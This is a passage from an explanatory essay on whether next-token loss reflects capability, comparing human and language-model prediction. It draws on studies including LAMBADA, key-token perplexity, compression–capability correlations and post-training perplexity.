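Barnett later worked out how the judge test relates to the loss. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he writes that in 2021 he had drawn a trend line through models' perplexities and noted when it would reach estimates of human perplexity. He came to think that this ignored important details, and turned to a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

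L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. None of them represents human perplexity. As N and D grow without limit, the last two terms approach zero and L approaches E. Under certain assumptions, E is the entropy of the text, and the other two terms are the reducible loss.

The reducible loss limits how quickly a judge can tell real text from the model's. Suppose a perfect judge, who knows all the probabilities, reads a real text. If the model's reducible loss is half a bit per token, each token gives the judge on average half a bit of evidence that the model didn't write the text. The judge needs 6.6 bits to reach odds of 100 to 1, which takes about 13 tokens. If the reducible loss is 0.01 bits per token, it takes about 660. A human judge would need more text in both cases.

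In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use this kind of reasoning to estimate how much training a model would need before a trained expert could no longer tell a long stretch of its work from a person's. They treat the result as an upper bound, since a model might automate the task long before its imitation is that good. A review on the website of Epoch AI, the research institute where Barnett worked, gives the example that if a judge needs several scientific papers to tell a model from a talented scientist, the model can do research about as well as the scientist.

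This argument fits with GPT-2's poor writing. GPT-2-small may have less reducible loss than a person but still far too much for its writing to pass as a person's. If a model had one bit of reducible loss per token, a perfect judge would need about seven tokens to tell its writing from a person's. Beating people at prediction therefore implies little about how well a model writes, but a model with almost no reducible loss would have to write like the people it imitates.

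Passing for a person is also an odd goal once models outperform people. A model that solved every problem in MATH would be easy to distinguish from both the student and the medallist.

### Writing in one order and predicting in another

A writer often decides how a passage will end before writing the beginning, but a predictor has to guess the beginning without knowing the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described this difference in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives a large number and then its two prime factors. The list's writer could choose two primes and multiply them, which is easy. A predictor sees the product first and has to factorize it, which is extremely hard. He concluded that models train on a task "harder than being an actual human".

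This is true of perfect prediction. In practice, a model can't factorize such numbers, so the best it can do is spread its probability over the digits. It loses a few bits on each digit of the first factor but makes up for them on ordinary text, so it can still have a lower loss than a person.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a small task to test whether training on next tokens teaches a model to look ahead. They start from the common defence that, because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities, a good enough next-token predictor can represent any way of writing or solving problems. The usual reply is that errors accumulate, so a 1% error rate per token spoils most answers of 200 tokens.

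They consider this reply superficial. A model with a 1% error rate still predicts the right token 99% of the time, so a program that checked its output and went back after an error might still reach the right answer. They worry instead that training may fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place.

In this task, several separate paths lead away from a starting point, like spokes from a hub. The model gets a shuffled list of the links between points, along with the starting point and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path from start to goal. This is easy to solve backwards, because only one link leads to the goal, only one leads to the point before it, and so on back to the start.

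During training, the model always receives the correct path so far. Once it has the first point after the start, it can find each later point by looking up the link from the current one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious cues. Only the first step requires looking ahead to the goal. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later points no longer help it learn to find a path, and it can't learn this from the first step alone.

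The researchers trained two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different design, on up to 200,000 examples until each model got every training example right. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as they would have by picking one at random, or one time in five with five paths. When given a randomly chosen first point, they almost always followed the path from there to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

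With five paths of four points each, and one token per point, the answer has five tokens including the start. The model always gets four of them right and gets the first step right one time in five, so its top-1 accuracy is 84%, but only 20% of its complete answers are right. Its loss is log2 5 bits on the first step and almost nothing on the rest, an average of 0.46 bits per token.

The models could learn the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal. Their accuracy rose sharply, even for a model that started with no earlier training. In another experiment, the correct path was hidden during training, and the models had to predict all its points from the list alone. Most graphs were too hard for them to learn this way, but with some of the easier ones they learned to find the right path on new graphs too.

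One of the transformers was GPT-2-large, which was pretrained on web text and predicts it better than people do. It failed at a puzzle that most people could solve with a pencil by working backwards from the goal.

The task is artificial, and its answers don't include intermediate steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that models can learn otherwise unlearnable problems from next-token prediction if the intermediate steps come before the answer, so their result counts less against models that write out their reasoning first. They guess that a similar failure happens with stories, though they say this would be hard to test. If a novel opens with a conflict, then explains and resolves it with a backstory, the author probably planned the backstory first. A model might learn to continue from a given backstory without learning to plan one, and then write arbitrary conflicts with forced endings.

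They also write that better next-token prediction doesn't show that a model can plan, and that the comparison with people may be confounded because models can store more general knowledge. The second concern applies more to GPT-3 than to GPT-Neo-125M, which has little capacity to store facts.

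## How little weight the loss gives to hard tokens

In the path puzzle, only one token in five required looking ahead to the goal, so a model that never learned to look ahead still got four tokens in five right. Such tokens probably make up a far smaller share of ordinary text. If so, being able to reason improves average loss only slightly, for a person as well as for a model.

This would explain how people can be more capable than a small model and still have a higher loss. The idea appears most directly in the comments on the 2022 post by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, where a commenter raised it against the reader who thought that the brain must contain an excellent text predictor. The commenter wrote that some aspects of prediction hardly matter in people's lives, such as the slight differences in wording and word order between two people describing the same thing. Other aspects matter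 a great deal, such as what someone is trying to communicate and what mood they are in. An adult might be much better than GPT-3 at the important aspects and much worse at the unimportant ones. If perplexity gives a lot of weight to the unimportant ones, the brain doesn't need to contain anything that matches GPT-3's perplexity.

The commenter raised this as a possibility the other reader hadn't ruled out, and said they expected it to be true. The post made a weaker claim. It described prediction as "substantially about guessing sentence structure and word choice", as well as about understanding the world, but did not estimate how much each contributes to the score.

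### One thousand tokens

Invented numbers show how the averaging works. Take a text of 1,000 tokens in which 20 need reasoning, and suppose that a person and a small model have these surprisals:

| | 20 tokens that need reasoning | 980 other tokens | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 bit each | 5 bits each | 4,920 bits | 4.92 bits |
| Small model | 7 bits each | 4 bits each | 4,060 bits | 4.06 bits |

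The model's overall loss is 0.86 bits lower than the person's, a perplexity of about 17 against 30. But on the 20 tokens, the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/128, while the person gives it 1/2. Anyone who tested only those tokens would conclude that the model can't reason.

If hard tokens make up a share h of the text, the person's loss is 5 − 4h and the model's is 4 + 3h. The two are equal when h is 1/7, so the person has the lower loss only if at least 143 of the 1,000 tokens need reasoning.

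Suppose the model learned to reason as well as the person and brought its surprisal on the 20 tokens down from 7 bits to 1. Its loss would fall by 0.12 bits per token. It could gain the same amount without any reasoning by raising the probability of each of the other 980 tokens by about 9%, for instance from 6.25% to 6.8%, which people reading its output would not notice.

Ward A, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the equal weighting with the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Someone writing a test would ask for the next word because it requires knowledge, but in the pretraining loss "Kenya" counts exactly as much as "rainy" or "capital". Ward A thinks people could predict better than even GPT-2 only on a small set of tokens heavily filtered for what people care about.

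In that sentence, the important word, "Kenya", is also one of the words that add the least to the loss. Any model trained on text where "Nairobi" often appears near "Kenya" will give "Kenya" a high probability, so the loss on it will be almost zero. "Rainy" adds several bits for any predictor, because "It was a" doesn't reveal the weather. The loss on a token therefore depends on how uncertain the predictor was, which has little to do with how much the token matters.

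Ward A doesn't regard the equal weighting of tokens as a weakness of models. GPT-4 rivals people on the tasks they care about most, even though pretraining never singled those tasks out, so Ward A argues that tests built around human concerns underestimate GPT-4. But GPT-4 also went through post-training, which favours the answers people want, so its success on those tasks isn't purely a side effect of predicting text.

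### A few hard tokens, or a small difference in every token

The thousand-token example confines the reasoning to 20 tokens. Competence could instead make a small difference at nearly every token, by changing how a predictor divides its probability among plausible and implausible words. The commenter's examples fit this better, since a speaker's mood slightly affects the choice of many words.

Imagine a story in which a kettle has been on the stove for ten minutes, and the next sentence starts "The kettle began to". Four words fit the scene and are equally common there: "boil", "steam", "bubble" and "whistle". Other words, such as "fall", would fit the sentence but not the story. A predictor's surprisal is then the sum of two parts:

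surprisal of the word = surprisal of a word that fits + surprisal of this word among those that fit.

Suppose four words fit the next spot in a story, and writers use them equally often. A person who has followed the story gives those words 98% of the probability, but always thinks of "boil" first and divides the 98% in the proportions 70, 10, 10 and 10. A model that has followed the story less well gives them only 80%, but divides it evenly.

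| | Probability on words that fit | Surprisal of a word that fits | Average surprisal among those that fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 98% | 0.03 bits | 2.62 bits | 2.65 bits |
| Model | 80% | 0.32 bits | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits |

The model puts ten times as much probability as the person does on words that make no sense in the story, but it still predicts better. Perfect understanding would lower its loss by only 0.32 bits.

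Researchers would test these two accounts differently. If competence shows at a few positions, they can score those positions separately and expect to see people ahead. If it is a small difference in every distribution, no selection of tokens will isolate it, but it should show in what the model writes, because a model that samples from its own distribution will choose a word that doesn't fit the story about one time in five.

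GPT-2 predicts well, but its writing soon becomes incoherent, as we would expect if the second account is right. This doesn't rule out the first account, since a story can also fall apart because the writer got one crucial word wrong.

### Last words that depend on the whole passage

LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, is the best-known attempt to pick out the hard positions. Shlegeris and colleagues set it aside because such a restricted collection is a poor measure of prediction on typical web text. But the restriction is an advantage when testing whether competence is concentrated in a few tokens.

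Denis Paperno and colleagues, who published LAMBADA in 2016, took the passages from novels. In an invented example that would pass their filter, Anna hides a letter in a teapot, and a few sentences later the passage ends, "When he had gone, she lifted the lid and took out the". The last sentence alone leaves dozens of possible next words, but anyone who remembers the letter is nearly certain of the right one.

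Models have improved enormously on it:

| Predictor | Words guessed right | Perplexity on the last word | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in the 2016 paper | Under 1% | | |
| Best model before GPT-2 on perplexity | | 99.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | 53%, or 63% with a filter | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3 without examples (2020) | 76% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 with examples (2020) | 86% | 1.92 | 0.9 |
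| People, according to OpenAI | | About 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

In 2022, Google's PaLM guessed about 90% of the words. Developers now seldom report LAMBADA, and the strongest models presumably do better still.

The scores of under 1% make the early models look worse than they were, because Paperno and colleagues first discarded passages whose last word was easy for the language models of the time to predict.

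Some of the remaining errors don't come from failing to follow the passage. OpenAI found that most of GPT-2's wrong answers were reasonable ways to continue the sentence but couldn't have ended it. Nothing in the prompt showed that the test always asks for a sentence's last word. Blocking very common words such as "the", which rarely end a sentence, raised GPT-2's accuracy from 53% to 63%. Giving GPT-3 a few examples of the task had a similar effect, cutting its loss from 1.6 bits to 0.9, although the examples contained no information about the story being tested.

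These figures can roughly replace the invented ones. If OpenAI's estimate is right, people are 2 to 3 bits ahead of the largest GPT-2 on LAMBADA's last words. On ordinary web text, they were behind GPT-2-small by about one bit or more. For the lead and the deficit to cancel out, a quarter to a third of all tokens would have to be like LAMBADA's last words. This calculation mixes two sizes of GPT-2 and relies on a human score that nobody measured, but no reasonable correction would lower the required share to what ordinary text contains.

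LAMBADA is therefore good evidence that people can predict selected tokens better than a small model and still do worse overall. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the missing word appears earlier in most of the passages, and in many it is a character's name. Finding it requires keeping track of who did what, which is harder than copying but easier than arithmetic or planning.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant context

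A model can also choose the positions that matter. Lizhe Fang and colleagues took this approach in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024), which studies why a model's perplexity on long documents is such a poor measure of how well it uses them. They thought that most tokens in a long document depend only on the last few sentences, so averaging over all tokens hides the few that show whether a model has used the rest of the document.

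To find those few, they had a strong model predict each token twice, once with the whole document as context and once with only the most recent part. A token counted as a key token if the longer context made it much more probable and its probability with the longer context was reasonably high. Suppose a character's surname has a probability of 1% given the last few pages and 60% given the whole novel. The surname is a key token, but the word "the" in the same sentence isn't if it has a probability of 40% with either context.

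Fang and colleagues then calculated perplexity on the key tokens only. Across models, lower perplexity on these tokens went with higher scores on long-document tests, with a correlation as strong as −0.96. Ordinary perplexity tracked the scores much less closely. When they trained models with extra weight on the key tokens, the models improved on those tests.

The result shows that an average over all tokens can completely hide an ability that shows up when only the right tokens are scored. Part of the strong correlation comes from the design, because the chosen tokens and the tests they are compared with both depend on distant text. The method also selects for recall more than for reasoning, and models are better than people at exact recall. If people took the same test, they might well do worse on the key tokens than on the others. Tokens that are hard for one predictor aren't necessarily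 hard for another, so the phrase "hard tokens" can mean different things for people and for machines.

### Reasoning before each prediction

If some tokens in ordinary text need reasoning, a model that reasons before it predicts should predict them better, and the size of the gain hints at how common they are. Qingxiu Dong and colleagues at Microsoft tried this in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025). At chosen points in a text, their model writes out its reasoning, then predicts the next token. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when the prediction matches the actual next token, which makes the reasoning that led to it more likely.

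The texts were competition mathematics, where reasoning should help more than almost anywhere else. The team also used a small model to filter out many easy positions so that training would focus on hard ones. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model predicted the right token only a few percentage points more often than a model of the same size that predicted without reasoning first. A comparable model that could already reason, but hadn't been trained to use reasoning for next-token prediction, did much worse when it reasoned first than when it predicted immediately.

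A gain of a few points is what we would see if few tokens depended on reasoning, but also if many did and the model reasoned badly. The experiment doesn't show which is true. The remaining errors may come from positions where the writer could have written something else. For example, reasoning can't determine whether a solution continues with "so" or "therefore".

The measure was top-1 accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning first also lowered the loss.

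People who played the token game were in a similar position to the model that hadn't practised. They could all reason before each guess, but they got 29% of the tokens right. If reasoning helped with a large share of tokens in web text, they should have scored higher.

### Small models and short phrases

If a small model's lead over people doesn't come from reasoning, the obvious candidate is the statistics of short phrases. Cassandra Jacobs and Morgan Grobol tested how closely models follow these statistics in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. They used 3,085 incomplete sentences that other researchers had already used with GPT-2, each completed by at least 100 people.

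For comparison, they built a 5-gram model from the English Wikipedia. It scores a token by how often that token followed the previous four tokens there. If that sequence of five never occurred, the model drops the earliest token, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the score by 0.4, repeating this until it finds a match. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the model can use at most "and feared encountering a", so its prediction can't take the word "bees" into account.

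Jacobs and Grobol then compared rankings. A rank correlation is 1 when two predictors put the candidate words in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Compared with the 5-gram model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion parameters) | 0.44 |
| People's answers | 0.18 |

The smaller model follows five-token statistics more closely than the larger one, and both follow them much more closely than people do. Removing repeated documents from the training text weakened the models' match with the 5-gram scores, mostly in the small models. This suggests small models learn some of their phrase statistics from passages that appear many times on the web.

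For the sentence about bees, people's five most common answers, such as "hive" and "wasp", all have to do with stinging insects. The five most likely tokens for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters included "swarm" and "bee", but also "pest" and "new", which is very common after "a" but has nothing to do with bees. The top five for the 2.8-billion-parameter model were "swarm", "bee", "colony" and what look like the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

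Some probability on "new" is correct for the model's task, however, because the sentence could easily go on "a new hive". The model was predicting one token of a text that might continue, while the people were finishing a sentence. Part of people's low correlation with the 5-gram model must come from this difference.

Noise must also lower the 0.18, because a hundred answers are too few to rank the rare ones reliably. But it also lowers the same answers' rank correlation with the neural models' probabilities, which was 0.38, so noise can't explain why one figure is about twice the other. People's answers seem to follow something that the neural models capture and short phrases don't.

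Another limitation is that psychologists wrote the sentences for experiments. Nearly all are seven to ten words long, and they lack the features of web pages that might favour models, such as formatting and stock wording. The study also compared models with people's answers rather than real continuations, so it can't show how much of any model's loss the short phrases account for.

Jacobs and Grobol's results give some support to the idea that competence is a small difference in many distributions. Larger models ranked people's answers better than smaller ones did, but the kinds of word they produced hardly changed. To measure this, Jacobs and Grobol represented each word by the contexts in which a model, or a group of people, had given it, and listed its 20 nearest neighbours. The people's lists overlapped with Pythia-70M's by 48.7%, and with those of Pythia-2.8B, which has 40 times as many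 parameters, by 49.8%. A larger model seems to give probability to much the same sorts of words as a small one, but to divide it among them more sensibly.

### Is the loss mostly about surface regularities?

Much of the loss is entropy, which even a perfect predictor can't avoid, so it doesn't measure skill. If a perfect predictor would lose 0.5 bits on each of the 20 hard tokens in the invented set of 1,000 and 3.6 bits on each of the others, the entropy is 3.54 bits per token, or 87% of the small model's loss of 4.06. Nobody knows the true percentage for any real text, but if the entropy is close to the loss of the best models, it makes up most of the loss of the others.

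The hard tokens make up a larger share of the loss once the entropy is subtracted. The 20 hard tokens account for 140 of the model's 4,060 bits, or 3.4%. But the model could reduce its loss by 6.5 bits on each of them and by only 0.4 on each of the rest. That is 130 bits against 392, so the hard tokens account for a quarter of the reducible loss. If the model then improves on the others until their loss is 3.7 bits each, the hard tokens account for 57% of the remaining reducible loss.

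Training responds to the reducible part of the loss. When a model already gives "stove" and "hob" the right probabilities, texts with "stove" make "stove" more likely, texts with "hob" make "hob" more likely, and over many texts the adjustments cancel. When reasoning would determine the token, the adjustments all push the model in the same direction. Learning to reason therefore lowers the loss, but a small model will usually lower it more by using its limited capacity on the other 980 tokens.

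As the thousand-token example shows, a model can match or beat a person's loss by being better at the easy tokens. This undermines a common argument for training on text, that because writing draws on logic, knowledge and an understanding of causes, a model that predicts as well as people do must have learned those things about as well as people have. The argument holds only for a model with almost no reducible loss, because such a model can improve only on the hard tokens.

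Published figures give a rough idea of how well a model can predict text from surface regularities. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook compares simple models that count words and short sequences in 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, with a vocabulary of about 20,000 words. The perplexity of 20.5 that Omohundro showed for GPT-3 was measured on a different collection of text from the same newspaper.

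| Predictor | Perplexity per word | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every word | 20,000 | 14.3 |
| How common each word is | 962 | 9.9 |
| The previous word | 170 | 7.4 |
| The previous two words | 109 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | 20.5 | 4.4 |

GPT-3's loss is 9.9 bits lower than that of a model that knows nothing. Counting sequences of up to three words achieves 7.5 bits of that reduction, or about three quarters, and word frequencies alone achieve 4.4. The exact share means little because the test articles and the treatment of rare words differ between the models. But it probably understates how much of GPT-3's improvement comes from knowing phrases, since GPT-3 also knows longer phrases and many more of them.

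The remaining 2.4 bits come partly from longer phrases and partly from following the passage, knowing facts and, occasionally, reasoning. They are a quarter of the total, but they include nearly everything that makes GPT-3 more useful than a table of word counts.

Facts are hard to classify as either reasoning or surface regularity. Predicting "Kenya" after "Nairobi, the capital of" is a matter of knowledge, but a table of five-word sequences would also get it right if the phrase were common enough. The table would fail to predict "Nairobi" after "She flew home to Kenya and landed in the capital," where a model has to know the fact apart from the phrase. Much of what large models know is of this second kind, and "surface regularity" is too narrow a term for it. Models also predict better than people partly because they have better memory, which is neither reasoning nor a surface feature of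 the text.

"Mostly surface regularities" is therefore a fair description of what a predictor has to learn to get from random guessing to the level of a small model. It is a wrong description of the small model's remaining loss, because much of that loss is entropy. It is also a doubtful description of the gap between small and large models, since the larger Pythia models predict better while depending less on short phrases.

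### Would a brain bother with surface regularities?

The reader who believed in the hidden predictor replied to the weighting argument that a learner with little capacity should learn only what brings an immediate reward, but that the brain has practically unlimited capacity. The senses also supply vastly more information than rewards do, and the brain can't tell in advance which details will matter, so this reader thought it should learn to predict all of them, including the unimportant ones.

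The commenter argued that human learning is sensitive to the value of information even at a low level, so people would never learn the unimportant details in the first place. Neither of them offered evidence. People clearly pick up some surface detail, since they can recognize an author's style or a foreign accent, but that is less than knowing how often writers in general prefer "that's" to "that is", which the loss rewards. The reading-time studies come closest to testing this, and they suggest that ordinary readers find text less predictable than strong models do.

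The same reader accepted that perplexity may not be the best measure, and thought the best one would be whatever predicts success on downstream tasks.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have had people and models predict the same tokens of ordinary text and then sorted the tokens by how much reasoning it takes to predict them. The 18,530 guesses from the token game would be a good start. New readers could mark, for each token in the passages, whether the earlier text determines it and what a person would have to work out to see that.

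People who didn't know the scores would have to label the tokens. Sorting tokens by whether players guessed them would guarantee that people did well on the tokens labelled easy for people, just as LAMBADA's filter guaranteed that people did well on LAMBADA. If one or two tokens in every hundred needed reasoning, and people led only on those, the thousand-token example would be roughly realistic. If people led by a little on every content word, setting aside the choice among synonyms, competence would have a small effect on many tokens throughout the text.

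Someone in the same comment thread suggested a version that needs no sorting. At each sentence or paragraph of a new, unpublished story, the reader or the model being tested has to tell the real continuation from three or four plausible ones written by a model. This doesn't require knowing how often writers choose "hob" over "stove", so a sense of where the story is going should count for much more than it does in the loss. The commenter expected people to do better on this than on single tokens. People probably would have in 2022, when models still wrote continuations that lost track of the story. It is much less certain that they could pick out the real continuation if a current model wrote the alternatives.

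## How far loss tracks capability from one model to another

There is good evidence that next-token loss tracks capability across language models, which counts against the idea that loss mostly reflects surface regularities. Developers spent years lowering this loss, and the resulting models, with some post-training, can write programs and solve competition problems. That would be surprising if loss had nothing to do with competence. It doesn't follow that a person's loss is a guide to what the person can do.

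### Thirty-one models near one line

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with a lower loss also do better on tasks. It covered 31 public base models, from 1.3 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and 12 tests of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. The paper calls a low loss "compression" because a program can use a model's predictions to store a text with about as many bits per token as the token's surprisal, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

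The models had different tokenizers, so Huang and colleagues measured the loss in bits per character. They measured it on web pages for comparison with the knowledge tests, on Python code for the programming tests and on mathematics papers for the mathematics tests, using about 100 million characters or more of each. The texts were recent, so the models had probably not trained on them. Every model got the same 1,900-token context, because a longer context would have lowered a model's loss.

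The correlation between a model's average loss and its average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a falling line. Typically they were about three points away from it. These are some of the results for the five knowledge tests:

| Model | Loss on web pages, bits per character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.649 | 47.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.612 | 51.1% |
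| Llama-2-13B | 0.581 | 55.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.527 | 63.1% |

Falcon-7B has the highest loss of the 19 general-purpose models and Llama-2-70B the lowest, but they differ by only about half a bit per token. In a straight-line fit to all 19, a difference in loss of 0.01 bits per character corresponds to about 1.4 points.

Loss tracks scores even on tests that don't use perplexity to choose the model's answer. Three of the five knowledge tests take the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so they are a kind of prediction. But the closest fit of the five was on TriviaQA, where models write out their answers, and the programming tests also fitted well. The choice of text matters more than the test format. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared the mathematics scores with the loss on web pages, or the knowledge scores with the loss on code.

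The mathematics fit also excludes Alibaba's three Qwen models because they gave some of the test questions suspiciously high probabilities, as if they had been trained on those questions. The reason is sensible, but the Qwen models mostly scored above the line, so excluding them made the fit look tighter.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, made a more controlled comparison by keeping the training text, tokenizer and design the same and varying the number of parameters and the amount of text. Models with the same loss did equally well on tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of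 school word problems, among these tasks. A straight line can therefore hold only over part of the range, and Huang and colleagues deliberately left out models that were too weak to show the abilities.

### A retest on newer code models

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the programming comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear relationship. They thought this was partly because the tests covered only Python and one kind of task. Base models also often answer in the wrong form or not at all. StarCoder2-3B, for example, returned 136 empty answers on one test.

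Xuyang and colleagues therefore trained each model briefly on 4,995 examples formatted like the tests. They drew the examples from public code that the models had probably seen, so that the models would learn the format rather than new skills. They stopped training once only about 1% of the answers were empty. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1. The researchers then tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages, and measured the models' loss on code that appeared on GitHub after their training.

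This time the loss had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, not the score itself. On a logarithmic curve, equal cuts in the loss multiply the score by the same factor, for example from 10% to 20% to 40%, while on a straight line they add the same number of points. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang's straight line was one end of this curve. They point out that the logarithmic fit had half the error of the straight one, but the two errors are hard to compare because they aren't in the same units.

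This procedure was chosen after the simple comparison had failed, which makes the high correlation a little less impressive. The fit was also clearly worse for any single kind of task. Loss does seem to track skill in code models, but the relationship shows up reliably only in an average over many tests, after accounting for formatting.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

Even among Huang's models, some with nearly the same loss have very different scores:

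| Model | Loss on Python code, bits per character | Average programming score |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.268 | 32.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.266 | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.262 | 46.6% |

These models are about the same size. On the line for code, a difference of 0.006 bits corresponds to less than two points, but the scores differ by 14. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek models were trained on private material resembling the tests, though they couldn't check. If so, a model can get much better at a certain kind of problem while its loss on code in general barely changes.

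Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, deliberately produced the same effect. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate its entropy, which can't be done for real text. Their models predicted a missing word from the words on both sides, a task related to next-token prediction. They tested each model by training a simple classifier to infer facts about a sentence's hidden grammatical structure from the model's internal representation of the sentence.

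They trained two models of the same size and design, one normally and one with an extra objective to do badly on the tests without raising the loss. They also constructed a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose internal representation is only the list of correct probabilities. The lowest possible loss on this text was 3.196 (probably in nats).

| | Loss | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
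| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training to do badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The perfect predictor has the worst test scores. Larger models scored 2 to 7 points higher than smaller ones with practically the same loss, and models kept improving on the tests after their loss stopped falling.

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, while these tests depend on how the model computes them. Someone who only used the models to fill in words would hardly notice a difference, so the result matters most for what developers can build by training a model further. The result also comes from models with almost no reducible loss left, and Liu and colleagues thought that getting that close to the minimum loss on real text would take too much computing.

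### Post-training can raise the loss

The same training step can also make a model more useful and worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured this in two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo. It compared the base models with versions post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. It measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, news stories published after the models came out, and conversations with assistants.

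The post-trained models consistently had higher perplexity than the base models they came from. This is unsurprising on web pages, because post-training had a different goal, but it was also true on the conversations, the kind of text that post-training prepares a model to write. When Li and colleagues trained both versions further on each collection, the post-trained models still had higher perplexity.

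Post-trained models put most of their probability on a few continuations. When they continue their own text, the most likely token has an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60 of a post-trained model's 100 answers to a prompt.

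Li and colleagues argue that writing long, coherent answers unavoidably conflicts to some degree with predicting other people's documents. To write such an answer, a model has to foresee what it will write later, but to predict other people's documents, its uncertainty has to match how unpredictable those documents are. This is a theoretical argument, and they tested only two families of models, from 2023 and 2024. Still, a post-trained model is more capable than its base model but has a higher loss, and the same is true of a person compared with GPT-2-small.

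### A theorem about confident mistakes

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (ICML 2026) that, under certain assumptions, a transformer can have a loss close to zero on a text and still predict it incorrectly.

In the copying task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop mark, then has to write the string out again. Suppose the model can confidently copy any opening stretch of some infinite string, however long. The theorem states that for every long enough stretch, there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, with a loss almost as low as on the stretch it copies correctly.

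Suppose a model has to copy a string of 10,000 zeros in which one zero has been changed to a one. In transformers of the usual kind, changing a tiny fraction of a long input changes the output probabilities only slightly. A model that was confident of a zero at every position before the change is therefore still confident, and it writes 10,000 zeros. The copy is wrong, but only at one token. If the model gave the correct digit there a probability of one in a million, that token adds about 20 bits to the loss, or 0.002 bits per token over the whole string. With a string of 100 digits, the same mistake would add 0.2 bits per token and be easy to see in the loss.

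The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model is a transformer that reads from left to right, and it encodes the positions of tokens in a mathematically bounded way, as most current models do.
- It always writes the token it finds most probable.
- It never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so that one mistake can't make the loss infinite.
- It can copy at least one string at any length.

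The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because real models eventually fail at copying. Veličković and colleagues therefore also ran the experiment with a small transformer and Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, comparing strings of zeros with strings of zeros that ended in a one. As the strings grew, the losses on the two kinds came closer together, while the models' chance of copying the final one collapsed. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to end the line too early.

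The theorem proves that such strings exist, but they could be rare, so it doesn't show that loss usually ranks models wrongly. Loss fails on these strings for the same reason it fails on Fang's long documents. It is averaged over thousands of easy tokens, so the one token that matters has little effect on it.

Veličković and colleagues also describe a problem that has nothing to do with averaging over a long text. Imagine a model that answers questions with two options and is always equally confident. If it is right a fraction a of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability c, then

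loss = −a × log2 c − (1 − a) × log2 (1 − c).

On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 70% of the time and 70% confident in each answer has a loss of 0.88 bits per question. A model that is right 75% of the time and 95% confident has a loss of 1.14 bits. The second model is more accurate, but someone choosing by loss would pick the first. At 95% confidence, the second model would have to be right 81% of the time to match the first model's loss.

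To find out how often this happens in practice, they trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 digits to say whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. They saved a copy of the model after every 100 of its 5,000 training steps and scored each one. On new strings of the lengths used in training, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, about the same as Huang's. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, so copies with a higher loss tended to score better, and the best copy had one of the worst losses. Even among copies of a single model, lower loss did not indicate greater skill on the longer strings.

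### Why the same number means something else for a person

Huang's line for the knowledge tests would predict far too low a score for people. It reaches zero at a loss of about 1 bit per character. The best of Cover and King's bettors had a loss of 1.29 bits, which on this line is a score of about −40%, but people get about 96% on HellaSwag, one of the five tests. The bettors predicted a different kind of text with a smaller alphabet, and no straight line can hold that far from the data. But a line that levelled off instead of going below zero would still give the bettor about the score of someone guessing.

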